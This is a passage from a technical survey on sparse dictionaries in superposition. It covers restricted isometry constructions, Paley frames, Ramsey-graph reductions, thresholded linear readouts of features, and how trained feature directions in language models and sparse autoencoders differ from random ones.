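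Suppose one atom overlaps k − 1 others by μ and those others are orthogonal to each other. Gershgorin's theorem bounds the distance of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues from 1 by (k − 1)μ, but the distance is at most √(k − 1)·μ, whatever the signs of the overlaps. A dictionary can therefore have some large overlaps and still satisfy the restricted isometry property, if they are spread thinly among the pairs of atoms and the rest are very small.

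Kümmerle and Mixon's atoms correspond to points with four coordinates modulo a prime p that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. They join two points if the differences (x, y, z, r) between their coordinates satisfy

x² + y² + z² = r² modulo p.

The dictionary has p⁴ atoms in (p − 1)(p² + 1) dimensions. Joined atoms have an inner product of about −1/p, and all other pairs about 1/p². For p = 11, this gives 14,641 atoms in 1,220 dimensions, close to the running example, with inner products of −0.091 and 0.008.

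The full set of points doesn't work because some lines contain p points that are all joined to each other. For p = 11, the Gram matrix of the atoms on such a line has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.09. Kümmerle and Mixon therefore keep only points whose last coordinate is a certain cubic function of the first three, plus one of L constants. Each line then contains at most 3L of the remaining points. A theorem of Joshua Zahl on incidences in finite geometry implies that any u ≤ p² of these points have at most on the order of L·u^(3/2) joined pairs. The large overlaps then contribute on the order of L√k·log(k)/p to δ_k, and by Gershgorin's theorem the small ones contribute about k/p². Both contributions tend to zero as p grows, for k up to p²/(log p)⁶. Since d is about p³, this allows k up to d^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

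Because of the logarithms, the formula p²/(log p)⁶ gives less than 1 at p = 11 and exceeds √d only when d is above about 10⁶⁰.

Kümmerle and Mixon credit the first proof to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which found it in one attempt. They then reworked the argument. A formalisation in Lean, a program that checks proofs, covers every result in the paper except the running time of the construction.

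They also prove that 2/3 is the limit for any argument based on absolute values. For any dictionary with d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, their inequality implies that no such bound on δ_2k can certify uniqueness beyond k = 56, or the success of basis pursuit (through δ_2k < 1/√2) beyond k = 34. Using the signs of the overlaps would not help with their own matrices, which contain atoms with so many large overlaps that δ_k is at least μ√(k − 1). Going beyond 2/3 therefore requires new matrices and probably an argument that uses cancellation.

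### Squares and higher powers modulo a prime

Much simpler matrices may do far better if certain conjectures in number theory hold. For a prime p, the *Paley equiangular tight frame* consists of the rows of the p by p Fourier matrix whose indices are squares modulo p, suitably scaled, plus one extra column. It has (p + 1)/2 rows and p + 1 columns. For p = 5, the columns are six equiangular vectors in three dimensions that point along the diagonals of an icosahedron.

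When p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, the inner product of atoms s and t from the Fourier part is χ(s − t)/√p. Here χ is 1 for nonzero squares modulo p and −1 for non-squares. Flat restricted isometry therefore requires that differences between members of two sets S and T are squares about as often as non-squares. The *Paley graph conjecture* asserts this for quite small sets: for every α > 0 there is a β > 0 such that, for large p,

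|the sum of χ(s − t) over s in S and t in T| ≤ p^(−β)|S||T|

whenever both sets have more than p^α members. Mathematicians have proved this when one of the sets has more than p^(1/2+α) members, but passing the square-root limit requires it for two sets of about √p members.

Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira (2014), in *A conditional construction of restricted isometries*, proved that a conjecture of this type gives the Paley frame restricted isometry of order p^γ for some γ above 1/2. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues (2012), in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property*, had conjectured a much higher order, p divided by a power of log p, which would nearly match random matrices. Satake and Gu (2020), in *On Compressed Sensing Matrices Breaking the Square-Root Bottleneck*, report that Arian and Yilmaz obtained order p^(5/7)/2 under a different conjecture when p leaves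 remainder 3.

An unconditional proof would also limit the size of certain groups in a graph. In this graph, two numbers modulo p are joined if their difference is a square. If c numbers are all joined to each other, each pair of the corresponding atoms overlaps by +1/√p, so δ_c is at least (c − 1)/√p. If the Paley frame had δ_k ≤ 1/3 for some k above √p, such a group could have at most about √p/3 members. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (Mixon, 2012) uses the frame to give a new proof of the best upper bound on group size then known, about √p.

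The Paley frame has only two atoms per dimension. Satake and Gu get about q atoms per dimension by replacing squares with qth powers, where q divides p − 1. Their matrix has (p + q − 1)/q rows and p columns. With p = 16,369 and q = 16, it has 1,024 rows, which correspond to 0 and the 1,023 nonzero sixteenth powers. Each inner product is 1/p times a sum of q − 1 Gauss sums, so the coherence is at most 15/√16,369 ≈ 0.117.

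Their theorem assumes the *generalised Paley graph conjecture*, which extends the Paley graph conjecture from χ to similar functions whose values are other roots of unity. For primes p where q lies between two small powers of p, the theorem gives restricted isometry of order d^γ with γ above 1/2. It is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for p = 16,369.

### Ramsey graphs

Gamarnik shows that when n is far larger than d, constructing an explicit matrix past the square-root limit would also solve a problem in combinatorics. The proof starts with a real dictionary with δ_k < 1 for some k ≥ 2√d + 1, whose atoms become the nodes of a graph. Each pair of atoms is coloured blue if its inner product is above 1/(2√d), red if it is below −1/(2√d), and white otherwise.

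Suppose every pair among c atoms is blue. A unit-length code with equal coefficients on these atoms maps to a vector whose squared length is at least 1 + (c − 1)/(2√d). At c = 2√d + 1 the squared length exceeds 1 by at least 1, which contradicts δ_k < 1. The same argument rules out red sets of that size. White sets have fewer than 2d atoms, because any 2d unit vectors in d dimensions include a pair that overlaps by more than 1/(2√d). For d = 1,024, no set of 65 atoms can have all its pairs blue or all its pairs red, and no set of 2,048 can have all its pairs white.

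Colourings without large single-colour sets are called *Ramsey graphs*. In a random colouring of n nodes, the largest such set has size at most of order log n, but finding an explicit colouring this good has been an open problem since Paul Erdős's work in 1947. Random matrices have restricted isometry of order 2√d + 1 when d is a suitable multiple of log² n. An explicit matrix of that shape with the same property would yield an explicit three-colouring whose single-colour sets have size at most of order log² n.

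In 2018, Gamarnik described even a fixed power of log n, however large, as out of reach. *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More* (Li, 2023) constructs explicit two-colour graphs that achieve some fixed power. Its abstract does not specify the power, so the order log² n may still be open.

The reduction doesn't show that the running example is hard. At d = 1,024 it applies to dictionaries with about 10¹⁴ atoms. With 16,384 atoms, the single-colour sets in a random three-colouring all have fewer than 20 nodes, so a limit of 2,048 is easy to meet. The constructions of Bourgain and colleagues and of Kümmerle and Mixon have n close to d, so the reduction doesn't apply to them either. Gamarnik's argument covers only real matrices, and he leaves the complex case open.

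### When no proof is available

In the July 2026 version of their textbook, Bandeira and colleagues describe matrices with restricted isometry as abundant but hard to certify. They list the construction of Bourgain and colleagues as the only one proven unconditionally to pass the √d limit, and the Paley frame as a conditional alternative. Kümmerle and Mixon have since proved a second construction unconditionally.

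Some matrices do lose the restricted isometry property at sparsity near √d. According to *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021), Gershgorin's bound gives the correct scaling for Steiner equiangular tight frames, which come from combinatorial designs. Kümmerle and Mixon note that matrices with minimal coherence often contain linearly dependent sets of order √d atoms, which rule out restricted isometry at that sparsity.

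Codes in an explicit dictionary can be unique well past the sparsity that coherence guarantees. In the dictionary built from sixteenth powers, the coherence bound of 0.117 guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 4, but by Chebotarëv's theorem every code with up to 512 active atoms is unique. The Paley frame for p = 2,053 has 1,027 dimensions and 2,054 atoms. Coherence guarantees uniqueness up to k = 23 there, and Mixon's 2012 proof of full spark extends this to 513. The margin by which uniqueness holds is unknown in both cases, as it is for most of the deterministic matrices that follow the Gaussian curve on typical codes. Calculating it directly is unlikely to work. Gamarnik cites work by Koiran and Zouzias showing that even approximating the restricted isometry constant is hard for typical matrices, assuming that it is hard to find a large clique hidden in a random graph.

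## Reading features with one thresholded linear map

A code can be unique and still be out of reach of a simple readout. Basis pursuit solves a new linear program for every vector h, whereas a layer of a neural network multiplies h by one fixed matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the readout from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues,

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

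where ReLU keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with every atom, and b shifts each result by a constant. For unit-length atoms, the reading of feature i before the shift is

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + the sum of xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over all j ≠ i.

The sum is the *interference* from the other active features. For on–off codes, the readout succeeds if x̂ᵢ is positive exactly when feature i is active.

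Each pair of the three colour atoms has inner product −1/2. Red alone gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for red, green and blue, and red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1. So with b = 0, ReLU leaves exactly the active colours positive when one or two are active. When all three are active, every reading is zero and the readout detects none of them.

### An exact test for every on–off code

Suppose that up to k features can be active. If feature i is inactive, its reading is highest when the active features are the k atoms with the largest positive overlaps with wᵢ. If it is active, its reading is lowest when the other k − 1 have the most negative overlaps. A single bias bᵢ works for all codes exactly when the highest inactive reading is below the lowest active one:

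(the sum of the k largest positive overlaps with wᵢ) + (the sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < 1.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout recovers the support of every on–off code with at most k active atoms if and only if this condition holds for every atom. The condition is easy to check because it only requires sorting each row of WᵀW, whereas the spark and restricted isometry constants are hard to compute.

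The left-hand side is at most (2k − 1)μ, so the test succeeds whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is the coherence condition from the first section, so for on–off codes it also guarantees that one thresholded linear map can read the support.

The square-root limit can be a real limit for this readout, even though many dictionaries have unique sparse codes beyond it. In an equiangular tight frame, the left-hand side equals (2k − 1)μ for any atom with enough overlaps of both signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that, in a real equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1, at most one atom can have overlaps that are mostly of one sign. The largest readable k is then ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. This formula does not apply to the colour atoms, which have n = d + 1. All their overlaps are negative, so only k − 1 of them count and the limit is k = 2.

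In the running example, with d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, the Welch bound gives 1/μ = 33.05, and the formula gives k = 17. No real equiangular tight frame has these dimensions, because 1/μ must be an odd integer unless n is d + 1 or 2d. If 1/μ were 33, the limit would be 16.

For Gaussian matrices, Ivanitskiy and colleagues bound the readable k through a simpler number k′, the largest k for which any k − 1 overlaps with an atom add up to less than 1 in absolute value. (This is Gershgorin's condition, stated here for unit-length atoms.) The readable k always lies between k′/2, rounded down, and k′. For n ≥ d ≥ 100, they prove that with probability at least 90 per cent

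½√(d/ln(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d),

up to rounding. In the running example this gives only 3 ≤ k′ ≤ 108. Applying the exact test to the typical size of the largest overlaps narrows the readable k to 4. For a typical atom, the five largest positive and four largest negative overlaps add up to about 1.03, so k = 5 fails. For k = 4 the corresponding sum is about 0.81, and the chance that any atom reaches 1 is roughly 2 per cent.

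### Other readout vectors

The rows of the readout matrix need not be the atoms. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows any matrix R with one readout vector rᵢ per feature. It distinguishes *linear representation*, which means h = Wx, from *linear accessibility*, which means that RᵀWx is close to x. Accessibility depends on the overlap rᵢ·wⱼ between one feature's readout vector and another feature's atom, so the atoms themselves may overlap heavily.

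The construction starts from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, p and q. The atoms are cᵢ + 3p and the readout vectors are cᵢ + 3q. Any two atoms overlap by about 0.9 after rescaling to unit length, because they share the direction p. The readout vectors are nearly orthogonal to p, so the readings stay accurate. But the cᵢ must be closer to orthogonal, which multiplies the number of dimensions in the bound by up to 256. If all atoms and readout vectors have length close to 1 and the readout error is small, however, each readout vector nearly coincides with its atom and different atoms are nearly orthogonal.

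Garg and colleagues require every entry of RᵀWx to be within ε of the true coefficient, for all k-sparse codes with coefficients between −1 and 1. For a sufficient number of dimensions, they take R = W with random entries ±1/√d. The interference is less than kμ, so a coherence of ε/k is enough, and such a matrix exists when d is of order

k² ln n/ε².

With their constants and ε = 1/2, this allows k = 2 in the running example.

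They also prove that, if ε > √5·k^(3/2)/√n, any W and R need d to be at least of order

(k²/ln k)·ln(n/k),

with a constant that depends on ε. The proof assumes a smaller d and finds a code that breaks the readout. Call two features interfering if the readout vector of one overlaps the atom of the other by more than ε/k. The matrix RᵀW has rank at most d, and a theorem of Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Applied to the rows and columns of any n/(4k + 1) features, it shows that at least one pair among them interferes. By Turán's theorem on graphs, interfering pairs must then be so common that some readout vector overlaps 2k atoms by more than ε/k. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. Switching on those k features moves the reading by more than ε, although the feature being read is off.

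The condition on ε keeps the submatrices large enough for Alon's theorem. In the running example with ε = 1/2, it requires k ≤ 9. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so it gives no numerical result for this example.

Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not change the asymptotic order of the bound. Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for on–off codes with k < √n, where the readout only has to put active and inactive readings on opposite sides of a threshold. An increasing activation function preserves the ranking of the readings, so a readout that succeeds with such a function also succeeds with a threshold alone.

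A nonlinearity can still help a lot on average. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues average the error over inputs, whereas Garg and colleagues require success on every sparse code.

### An explicit ceiling

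A simpler argument uses the inequality behind the Welch bound, which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) restates in a form that holds for any W and R. If each readout vector is scaled so that rᵢ·wᵢ = 1, the squared entries of RᵀW add up to at least n²/d. The squared overlaps between some feature's readout vector and the other atoms must therefore total at least (n − d)/d, which is 15 in the running example.

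Suppose the readout handles every on–off code with k active atoms. By the same argument as in the exact test, the absolute values of this feature's k − 1 largest overlaps sum to less than 1. Every other overlap is then at most 1/(k − 1) in absolute value, and the squares of all the overlaps sum to less than 16,383/(k − 1)². So (k − 1)² is below 1,093, and k is at most 34.

No dictionary with 16,384 atoms in 1,024 dimensions can do better with any linear readout and thresholds. Yet in a Gaussian dictionary of that size, every code with at most k = 512 nonzero entries is unique, and basis pursuit recovers every code with up to about 44.

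Borobia and colleagues also find the readout vector that minimizes total squared interference for a given dictionary. It is a multiple of (WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, or simply of the atom wᵢ when the dictionary is a tight frame. For the Gaussian dictionary, this choice lowers the total only from about 16 to 15.

### Random supports and Bernstein's inequality

The codes that break the readout are rare, because their active atoms must have the largest overlaps with one particular atom, and with the right signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore also consider a fixed dictionary in which each feature is active independently with probability p. The expected number of active features is k = pn. Their bias subtracts half of the signal and the average interference:

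bᵢ = −1/2 − p·(the sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over j ≠ i).

For unit-length atoms, the input to ReLU becomes

(xᵢ − 1/2) + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)(xⱼ − p) over j ≠ i.

The first part is 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one, so the readout is correct if the sum stays below 1/2 in absolute value for every i.

The terms of the sum are independent and have mean zero, and none exceeds μ in absolute value. Their variances add up to at most p‖Wᵀwᵢ‖², which is at most p‖W‖². Bernstein's inequality bounds the tail of such a sum. If the terms are at most μ in size and their variances total at most V, the sum reaches t in absolute value with probability at most

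2 exp(−(t²/2)/(V + μt/3)).

Setting t = 1/2 and adding up over all n features gives a total failure probability of at most η whenever

p‖W‖² ≤ 1/(8 ln(2n/η)) − μ/6.

For a tight frame ‖W‖² = n/d, and the condition becomes

k ≤ d·[1/(8 ln(2n/η)) − μ/6].

If μ is much smaller than 1/ln n, an expected k of order d/ln n is therefore readable.

In the running example, a failure probability of 1 per cent makes the first term 0.0083. At the Welch bound the second term, which accounts for coherence, is 0.0050, so the theorem allows an expected 3.4 active features. Without that term it would allow 8.5. The theorem gives no guarantee when μ is above 0.05, so it does not cover the Gaussian dictionary, which has μ ≈ 0.18.

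A second version of the theorem also bounds the error of the recovered values, after doubling the output of the readout. At this size, it gives no guarantee even if each value only has to be within 1/2 of the truth.

The theorem for typical codes thus allows fewer active features than the 17 that an ideal equiangular frame allows for every code. The worst-case result is also better for random supports. If 9 features are active on average, more than 17 are active only about half a per cent of the time, so the readout succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. Bernstein's inequality gives a weaker bound because it uses only the largest overlap and the total variance. The interference in an equiangular frame with μ ≈ 1/33 can reach 1/2 only if at least 17 active atoms have overlaps of the same sign.

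The order reverses in higher dimensions. Throughout the table there are sixteen atoms per dimension, the failure probability is 1 per cent and the coherence equals the Welch bound.

| Dimensions d | Expected k for random supports | k for every code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 | 17 |
| 4,096 | 20 | 33 |
| 16,384 | 94 | 66 |

The two columns are equal, at about 48, when d is about 8,600. When both theorems are applied to random supports, so that the number of active features varies, the random-support theorem becomes the stronger of the two at about d = 4,400.

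### A given code and a random dictionary

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, removes the coherence term by making the dictionary random. The atoms are independent and uniform on the unit sphere. The support is fixed, and the coefficients are at most 1 in absolute value and independent of the atoms. Without noise, every entry of Wᵀh is within ε of the true coefficient with probability at least 1 − η if

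d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/η).

The proof fixes one atom wᵢ. Its inner product U with a random unit vector satisfies E[e^(λU)] ≤ e^(λ²/(2d)) for every λ, where E is the average. The interference is a sum of at most k such independent inner products, each multiplied by a coefficient, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Summing this probability over all n features gives the result. An active feature receives interference from only k − 1 others, so its reading is slightly more reliable than an inactive one's.

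For on–off codes, ε = 1/2 is enough, and the condition becomes d ≥ 8k ln(2n/η). This is Ivanitskiy and colleagues' condition for tight frames, without its μ term. In the running example, it allows k = 8 with a failure probability of 1 per cent. If h also contains noise, part of ε has to be reserved for it. Reserving a fifth raises the required d by a factor of 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56.

The probability is taken over both the dictionary and the input, although Vompa describes the result as covering the per-input regime in which networks typically operate. Applying the result to a single dictionary therefore requires the averaging argument used earlier for basis pursuit. At k = 6 the bound on the failure probability is about 0.00002, so fewer than 0.2 per cent of random dictionaries fail on more than 1 per cent of the codes. As before, the codes must be independent of W. The theorem of Ivanitskiy and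 colleagues applies to any given dictionary, including a trained one, once its coherence and spectral norm are known, but it assumes that features switch on independently.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of all the readings for a Gaussian dictionary and a random support, which lets us check how loose Vompa's bound is. The readings of inactive features are normal with mean zero and standard deviation close to √(k/d), and those of active features scatter around 1 by about the same amount. Because there are far more inactive features, their largest reading is usually further from 0 than the smallest active reading is from 1, so the best threshold is above 1/2.

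Li and colleagues use this to compute sharp thresholds for networks that evaluate logical functions of several features, such as whether two features are both active. Applied to one feature at a time, their formulas require about 8k ln n dimensions with the threshold at 1/2 and about

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

with the best threshold. When ln k is small compared with ln n, this approaches 2k ln n. Below it the expected number of wrong readings grows without bound, even if each readout vector is any function of its own atom.

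These formulas hold in the limit of large sizes. For the running example, the distribution of the readings gives a failure probability below 1 per cent up to k = 10 with the threshold at 1/2, and up to k = 14 with a threshold near 0.6. Basis pursuit is equally reliable up to about k = 150. The thresholded map reads each feature separately and treats all the others as noise, whereas basis pursuit fits the whole vector h at once.

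### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two growth rates to compare linear and nonlinear readouts at the scale of a language model. For n = 1,000,000 features with k = 100 active, it puts the required dimension at about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two.

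Both figures come from formulas with unknown constants, set here to 1. The first is k ln(n/k) = 921, and the second is k² ln(n/k)/ln k = 20,000. The statistical dimension gives the true threshold for basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary. That threshold is about 1,310 dimensions at this n and k, and 99 per cent reliability takes about 1,410. With 920 dimensions, basis pursuit would almost always fail.

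Even this comparison is uneven, because 1,310 is for a typical code and 20,000 comes from a bound that holds for every code. The next table separates the two cases. Its basis pursuit figures for every code use Donoho and Tanner's exponents for the strong threshold, and its figures for the thresholded map use on–off codes.

| Readout with a Gaussian dictionary | Typical code, 99 per cent reliability | Every code |
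|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | 1,410 | about 3,900 |
| One thresholded linear map, best threshold | 9,300 | more than 600,000 |

Better dictionaries reduce the last figure. The ceiling argument shows that any dictionary and linear readout need at least 9,700 dimensions to handle every on–off code with 100 active features. An equiangular tight frame would need about 38,000, if one existed at this size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' figure of 20,000 lies between these values, but their formula does not show that 20,000 dimensions are necessary or sufficient.

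Their conclusion for 4,096 dimensions still holds. Basis pursuit recovers typical codes with a wide margin and all codes with a narrow one, while a thresholded linear map reads typical codes only up to about 45 active features. For typical codes, the linear readout needs between six and seven times as many dimensions as basis pursuit, compared with the factor of 22 that their figures suggest. These numbers assume that h is exact, that the dictionary is known and that its atoms are random. In a trained network, we would have to measure how close the atoms are to random.

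## How trained feature directions differ from random ones

The results on typical codes rest on five premises about the dictionary and the codes.

| Premise | What it does in the proofs |
|---|---|
| Atoms are spread out | Keeps every inactive atom far from the span of the active ones |
| The spectrum of W is even | Stops many small overlaps from adding up in one direction |
| Supports do not depend on the geometry | Makes badly conditioned sets of atoms rare |
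| Signs are random | Makes the interference from active atoms cancel |
| Codes are exactly sparse | Allows exact recovery instead of approximate recovery |

Theories about networks often make similar assumptions. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) study how to compare two networks that store the same features. Their formulas assume that features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and they test the formulas on Gaussian dictionaries before turning to trained models. In trained networks, the overlaps between atoms look nearly random on average, but the supports and signs do not.

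### Average overlaps in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps between rows of the output heads of language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. The output head is the matrix that turns a model's last hidden vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The paper treats each token as a feature and its row of the matrix, scaled to unit length, as its direction. Although the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and the hidden spaces have at most a few thousand dimensions, every token has a row of nonzero length.

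In models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/d, as it would for random directions. The data were noisy, and no line was fitted to them. The measurements included the mean and variance of the absolute overlaps but not the largest overlap.

An average squared overlap near 1/d is weak evidence that sparse codes are unique, because no dictionary can have a much lower average. With d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, the Welch bound requires an average of at least 0.00092, and a Gaussian dictionary has 0.00098. Replacing one Gaussian atom with a copy of another changes the average by less than one part in 100,000, but no code that uses either atom is unique any more. In the earlier dictionary of 8,192 near-identical pairs, where basis pursuit can fail with four active atoms, the average is only 6 per cent higher than in a Gaussian dictionary,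 a difference that noisy data would hide.

Tokens that appear in similar contexts may also have directions with large overlaps. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", and Liu, Liu and Gore argue that such shared contexts push the directions of those tokens together.

Their toy models show how an average can combine two groups of atoms. They trained small autoencoders with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features whose frequencies followed a power law. In the models that represented all the features, the frequent ones had average squared overlaps close to the Welch bound. When the features had similar frequencies, these overlaps also varied less than those of random vectors. The rare features had larger overlaps, and some of their averages stayed near 1 as the dimension d grew.

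The frequent group had around d²/2 features. Output heads have fewer tokens than that, which may make it easier for all their directions to be nearly orthogonal.

The average squared overlap also constrains the spectrum, but only weakly. In the running example, an average 11 per cent above the Welch bound is compatible with a single direction that raises ‖W‖² to about 180, compared with 16 for a tight frame. With k = 30, the spectral term (k/n)‖W‖² in Tropp's theorem would then be 0.33 instead of 0.03.

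### Leverage in released dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues measured the *leverage* of each atom,

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

The leverages add up to d, so they average 1/16 in the running example. Any linear readout of feature i has total squared interference of at least 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage. This minimum is 15 at the average leverage and 31 at half the average.

Leverage also describes the subspace of solutions to Wz = 0, which determines whether basis pursuit succeeds. The i-th coordinate vector in code space has a component of squared length 1 − hᵢ in this subspace, so the lower a feature's leverage, the closer its coordinate vector lies to the subspace. For a Gaussian dictionary, the subspace is randomly oriented and all the leverages are nearly equal. Multiplying W on the left by an invertible matrix can change its spectrum, but it does not affect the leverages or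 basis pursuit.

The summary ratio is the average of 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the leverage of atom i, divided by the lowest value that average can take, which is (n − d)/d for n atoms in d dimensions. It equals 1 exactly when all the leverages are equal. The ratio was higher than that of a Gaussian dictionary of the same shape for all 40 trained dictionaries tested: 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders and 16 weight matrices from the feed-forward layers of LFM2.5-350M, a hybrid language model. These dictionaries have 576 to 4,096 dimensions and between 4.5 and 85 atoms per dimension.

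| Dictionaries | Ratio to the lowest possible interference | Relative spread of the leverages |
|---|---|---|
| 40 released dictionaries | 1.0055–1.2018 | 0.090–0.469 |
| 7 matched Gaussian dictionaries | 1.0000–1.0005 | 0.005–0.020 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 | 0.060–0.078 |

The randomly initialised control tests whether autoencoder training alone makes leverage uneven. EleutherAI had trained autoencoders with the same recipe and data on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. In each of ten layers, the autoencoder for the trained model had the higher ratio. The excess therefore comes mainly from what the model learned, although only one pair of models was compared.

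The ratio varied more with layer depth than with the number of atoms. The highest ratio, 1.2018, came from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, while that model's last layer had a ratio of 1.0178. In Pythia-160m, increasing the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 atoms per dimension raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073.

These differences from random directions are modest. Qwen3-8B's dictionaries have sixteen atoms per dimension, like the running example. At a ratio of 1.2, the least possible interference averages 18 instead of 15, so a linear readout with random supports could handle about a sixth fewer active features.

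Trained dictionaries differ more from random ones in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues also computed a number of active features at which there is certain to be a feature whose on–off state no linear readout with a threshold can always recover. In the released dictionaries, this number was between 13 and 45, which is 4 to 40 lower than for Gaussian dictionaries of the same shape.

A perfect ratio does not imply unique codes. Borobia and colleagues point out, for example, that a dictionary made of sixteen copies of the coordinate vectors has exactly equal leverages. Their method also counts autoencoder features that never activate, even though these don't affect the model's computation.

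### Features that occur together

In the random-support model, the chance that two features are active together does not depend on the angle between their atoms. Training links the angle to co-activation because interference affects the loss only on inputs that occur. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes *alternating* interference, where only one of two overlapping features is active and the readout must not detect the other as active, from *simultaneous* interference, where both are active and distort each other's values.

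If two independent features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, exactly one is active on about 2 per cent and both on 0.01 per cent. In toy models, features that occur together tend not to overlap, while features that rarely occur together can. Features that exclude each other, such as different phrases in the same position, can share directions with little harm.

Elhage and colleagues found that their models placed correlated features at right angles if there was room. With less room, the models placed these features as close together as possible, and with still less they kept only the features' main common direction. Anti-correlated features tended to point in opposite directions.

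Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this on real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia-based dataset, then trained an autoencoder to compress these binary lists. With this method the true codes and the true dictionary are both known, whereas for a language model they are unknown.

With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to December.

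A random draw would therefore seldom produce these active sets. A text about the calendar can easily mention all twelve months, but a uniformly random support of 50 atoms out of 16,384 contains the atoms for all twelve with probability about 10⁻³¹.

### A cluster of 32 similar atoms

Suppose that 32 atoms of the running example's Gaussian dictionary share a direction p, so that each has the form

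w = √c·p + √(1 − c)·q,

where p and the 32 vectors q are independent Gaussian vectors of length about one. Any two atoms in the cluster then overlap by about c. When the whole cluster is active, the smallest singular value of W_S is √(1 − c) times that of a random set of nearly the same size. The table compares clusters with 32 ordinary atoms. The last two columns apply the statistical-dimension formula for correlated atoms, assuming that no other atoms are active.

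| Overlap in the cluster | Smallest singular value | Dimensions basis pursuit needs, all signs equal | Dimensions basis pursuit needs, half the signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random set) | 0.83 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 55 | 440 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 46 | 1,400 |

If two atoms in the cluster have an overlap of 0.9, replacing one with the other at the same coefficient of 1 moves h by 0.45, compared with 1.41 for two ordinary atoms. Even when the support is known, the error in the coefficients can be up to 3.8 times the error in h for the cluster, compared with 1.2 times for a random set. The chance that a random set of 32 atoms is exactly this cluster is about one in 10⁹⁹, but a topic that activates the whole cluster can make it a common support.

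The cluster raises both the average squared overlap and the leverage ratio of Borobia and colleagues by only about 0.3 per cent. If all 16,384 atoms belonged to such clusters, the average squared overlap would rise to about 2.6 times its Gaussian value, but the leverage ratio would stay close to 1 because the clusters would affect every atom equally.

As with the near-identical pairs, the effect on basis pursuit depends on the signs. At an overlap of 0.9, basis pursuit fails with 1,024 dimensions if half of the signs are reversed. If all the signs agree, it needs fewer dimensions than for a random support, even when only half of the cluster is active. For the half-active cluster, the same method gives about 40 dimensions.

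A thresholded linear map that reads each feature with its own atom fails in that case. With 16 members of the cluster active at strength 1, an inactive member has a reading of about 14.4, but with 15 active, an active member has a reading of about 13.6. So no fixed threshold can separate active from inactive members when the number of active members varies.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues explain how overlap between co-occurring features can improve the readout. Suppose that two features always have equal values, and give each the same direction in one dimension, with squared length 1/2. The reading of the first feature is

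½x₁ + ½x₂ = x₁.

Half of the reading is interference from the second feature, but the total is exactly right. In general, if the features' values vary in at most d independent directions, a linear autoencoder can have WᵀW equal to the projection onto those directions. It then reconstructs every code exactly, with the bias supplying any constant offset. The interference in reading i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

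The shared arrangement also has a smaller sum of squared weights, so weight decay favours it. The squared lengths of its atoms add up to d, which is 1,024 in the running example. If every feature had an atom of length one, the total would be n, which is 16,384.

Such a dictionary can determine the codes that occur in the data even when sparse codes in general are not unique, because the alternative codes do not occur. Basis pursuit does not use information about which codes occur, so it may return one that never does. A decoder fitted to the data can use the correlations between features, but it may fail on an input with an unusual combination of them.

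The word autoencoders use both mechanisms. A linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance of the months, although no two months had orthogonal directions. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder.

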